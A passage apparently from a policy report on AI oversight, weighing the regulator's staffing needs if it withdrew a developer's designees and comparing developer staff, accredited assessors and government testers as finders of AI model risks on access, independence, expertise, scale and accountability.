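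The criteria are easy to write, but acting on them takes many staff. If the regulator withdrew one developer's designees, it would have to make their 16 findings on each of four models, which would take about nine people for a year even on the less labor-intensive assumption. Without that spare capacity, the regulator and the developer would both know that the regulator could not carry out a threat to withdraw the designees.

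### The three finders compared

Stein and colleagues rate types of auditor on independence, resources, competence and access. The table compares the three candidates for AI on similar criteria, plus accountability.

| | Developer's own staff | Accredited assessors | Government testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The fullest, including training records and models in internal use | Whatever the developer or the law allows; close to an employee's when they work inside the company | Depends on the developer's agreement in the United States and United Kingdom, backed by law in the EU; some can use classified information |
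| Independence | Weak, because the developer pays them and they often own shares in it | Depends on who chooses and pays them; weak if the developer does both | Strong towards developers, weaker towards politicians |
| Expertise | The deepest on their own models, but they may share their colleagues' blind spots | High in a few organisations, which tend to specialise | Strong on hacking and weapons; low pay makes recruitment hard |
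| Scale | The largest, and it grows with the company | Small now; could grow with steady funding and training | Small now; direct testing of every leading model could take hundreds of people |
| Accountability | To their employer alone, unless the law makes them designees | Can lose accreditation, but only if somebody repeats enough of their work to find the errors | To elected officials, and to the public if they are free to publish |
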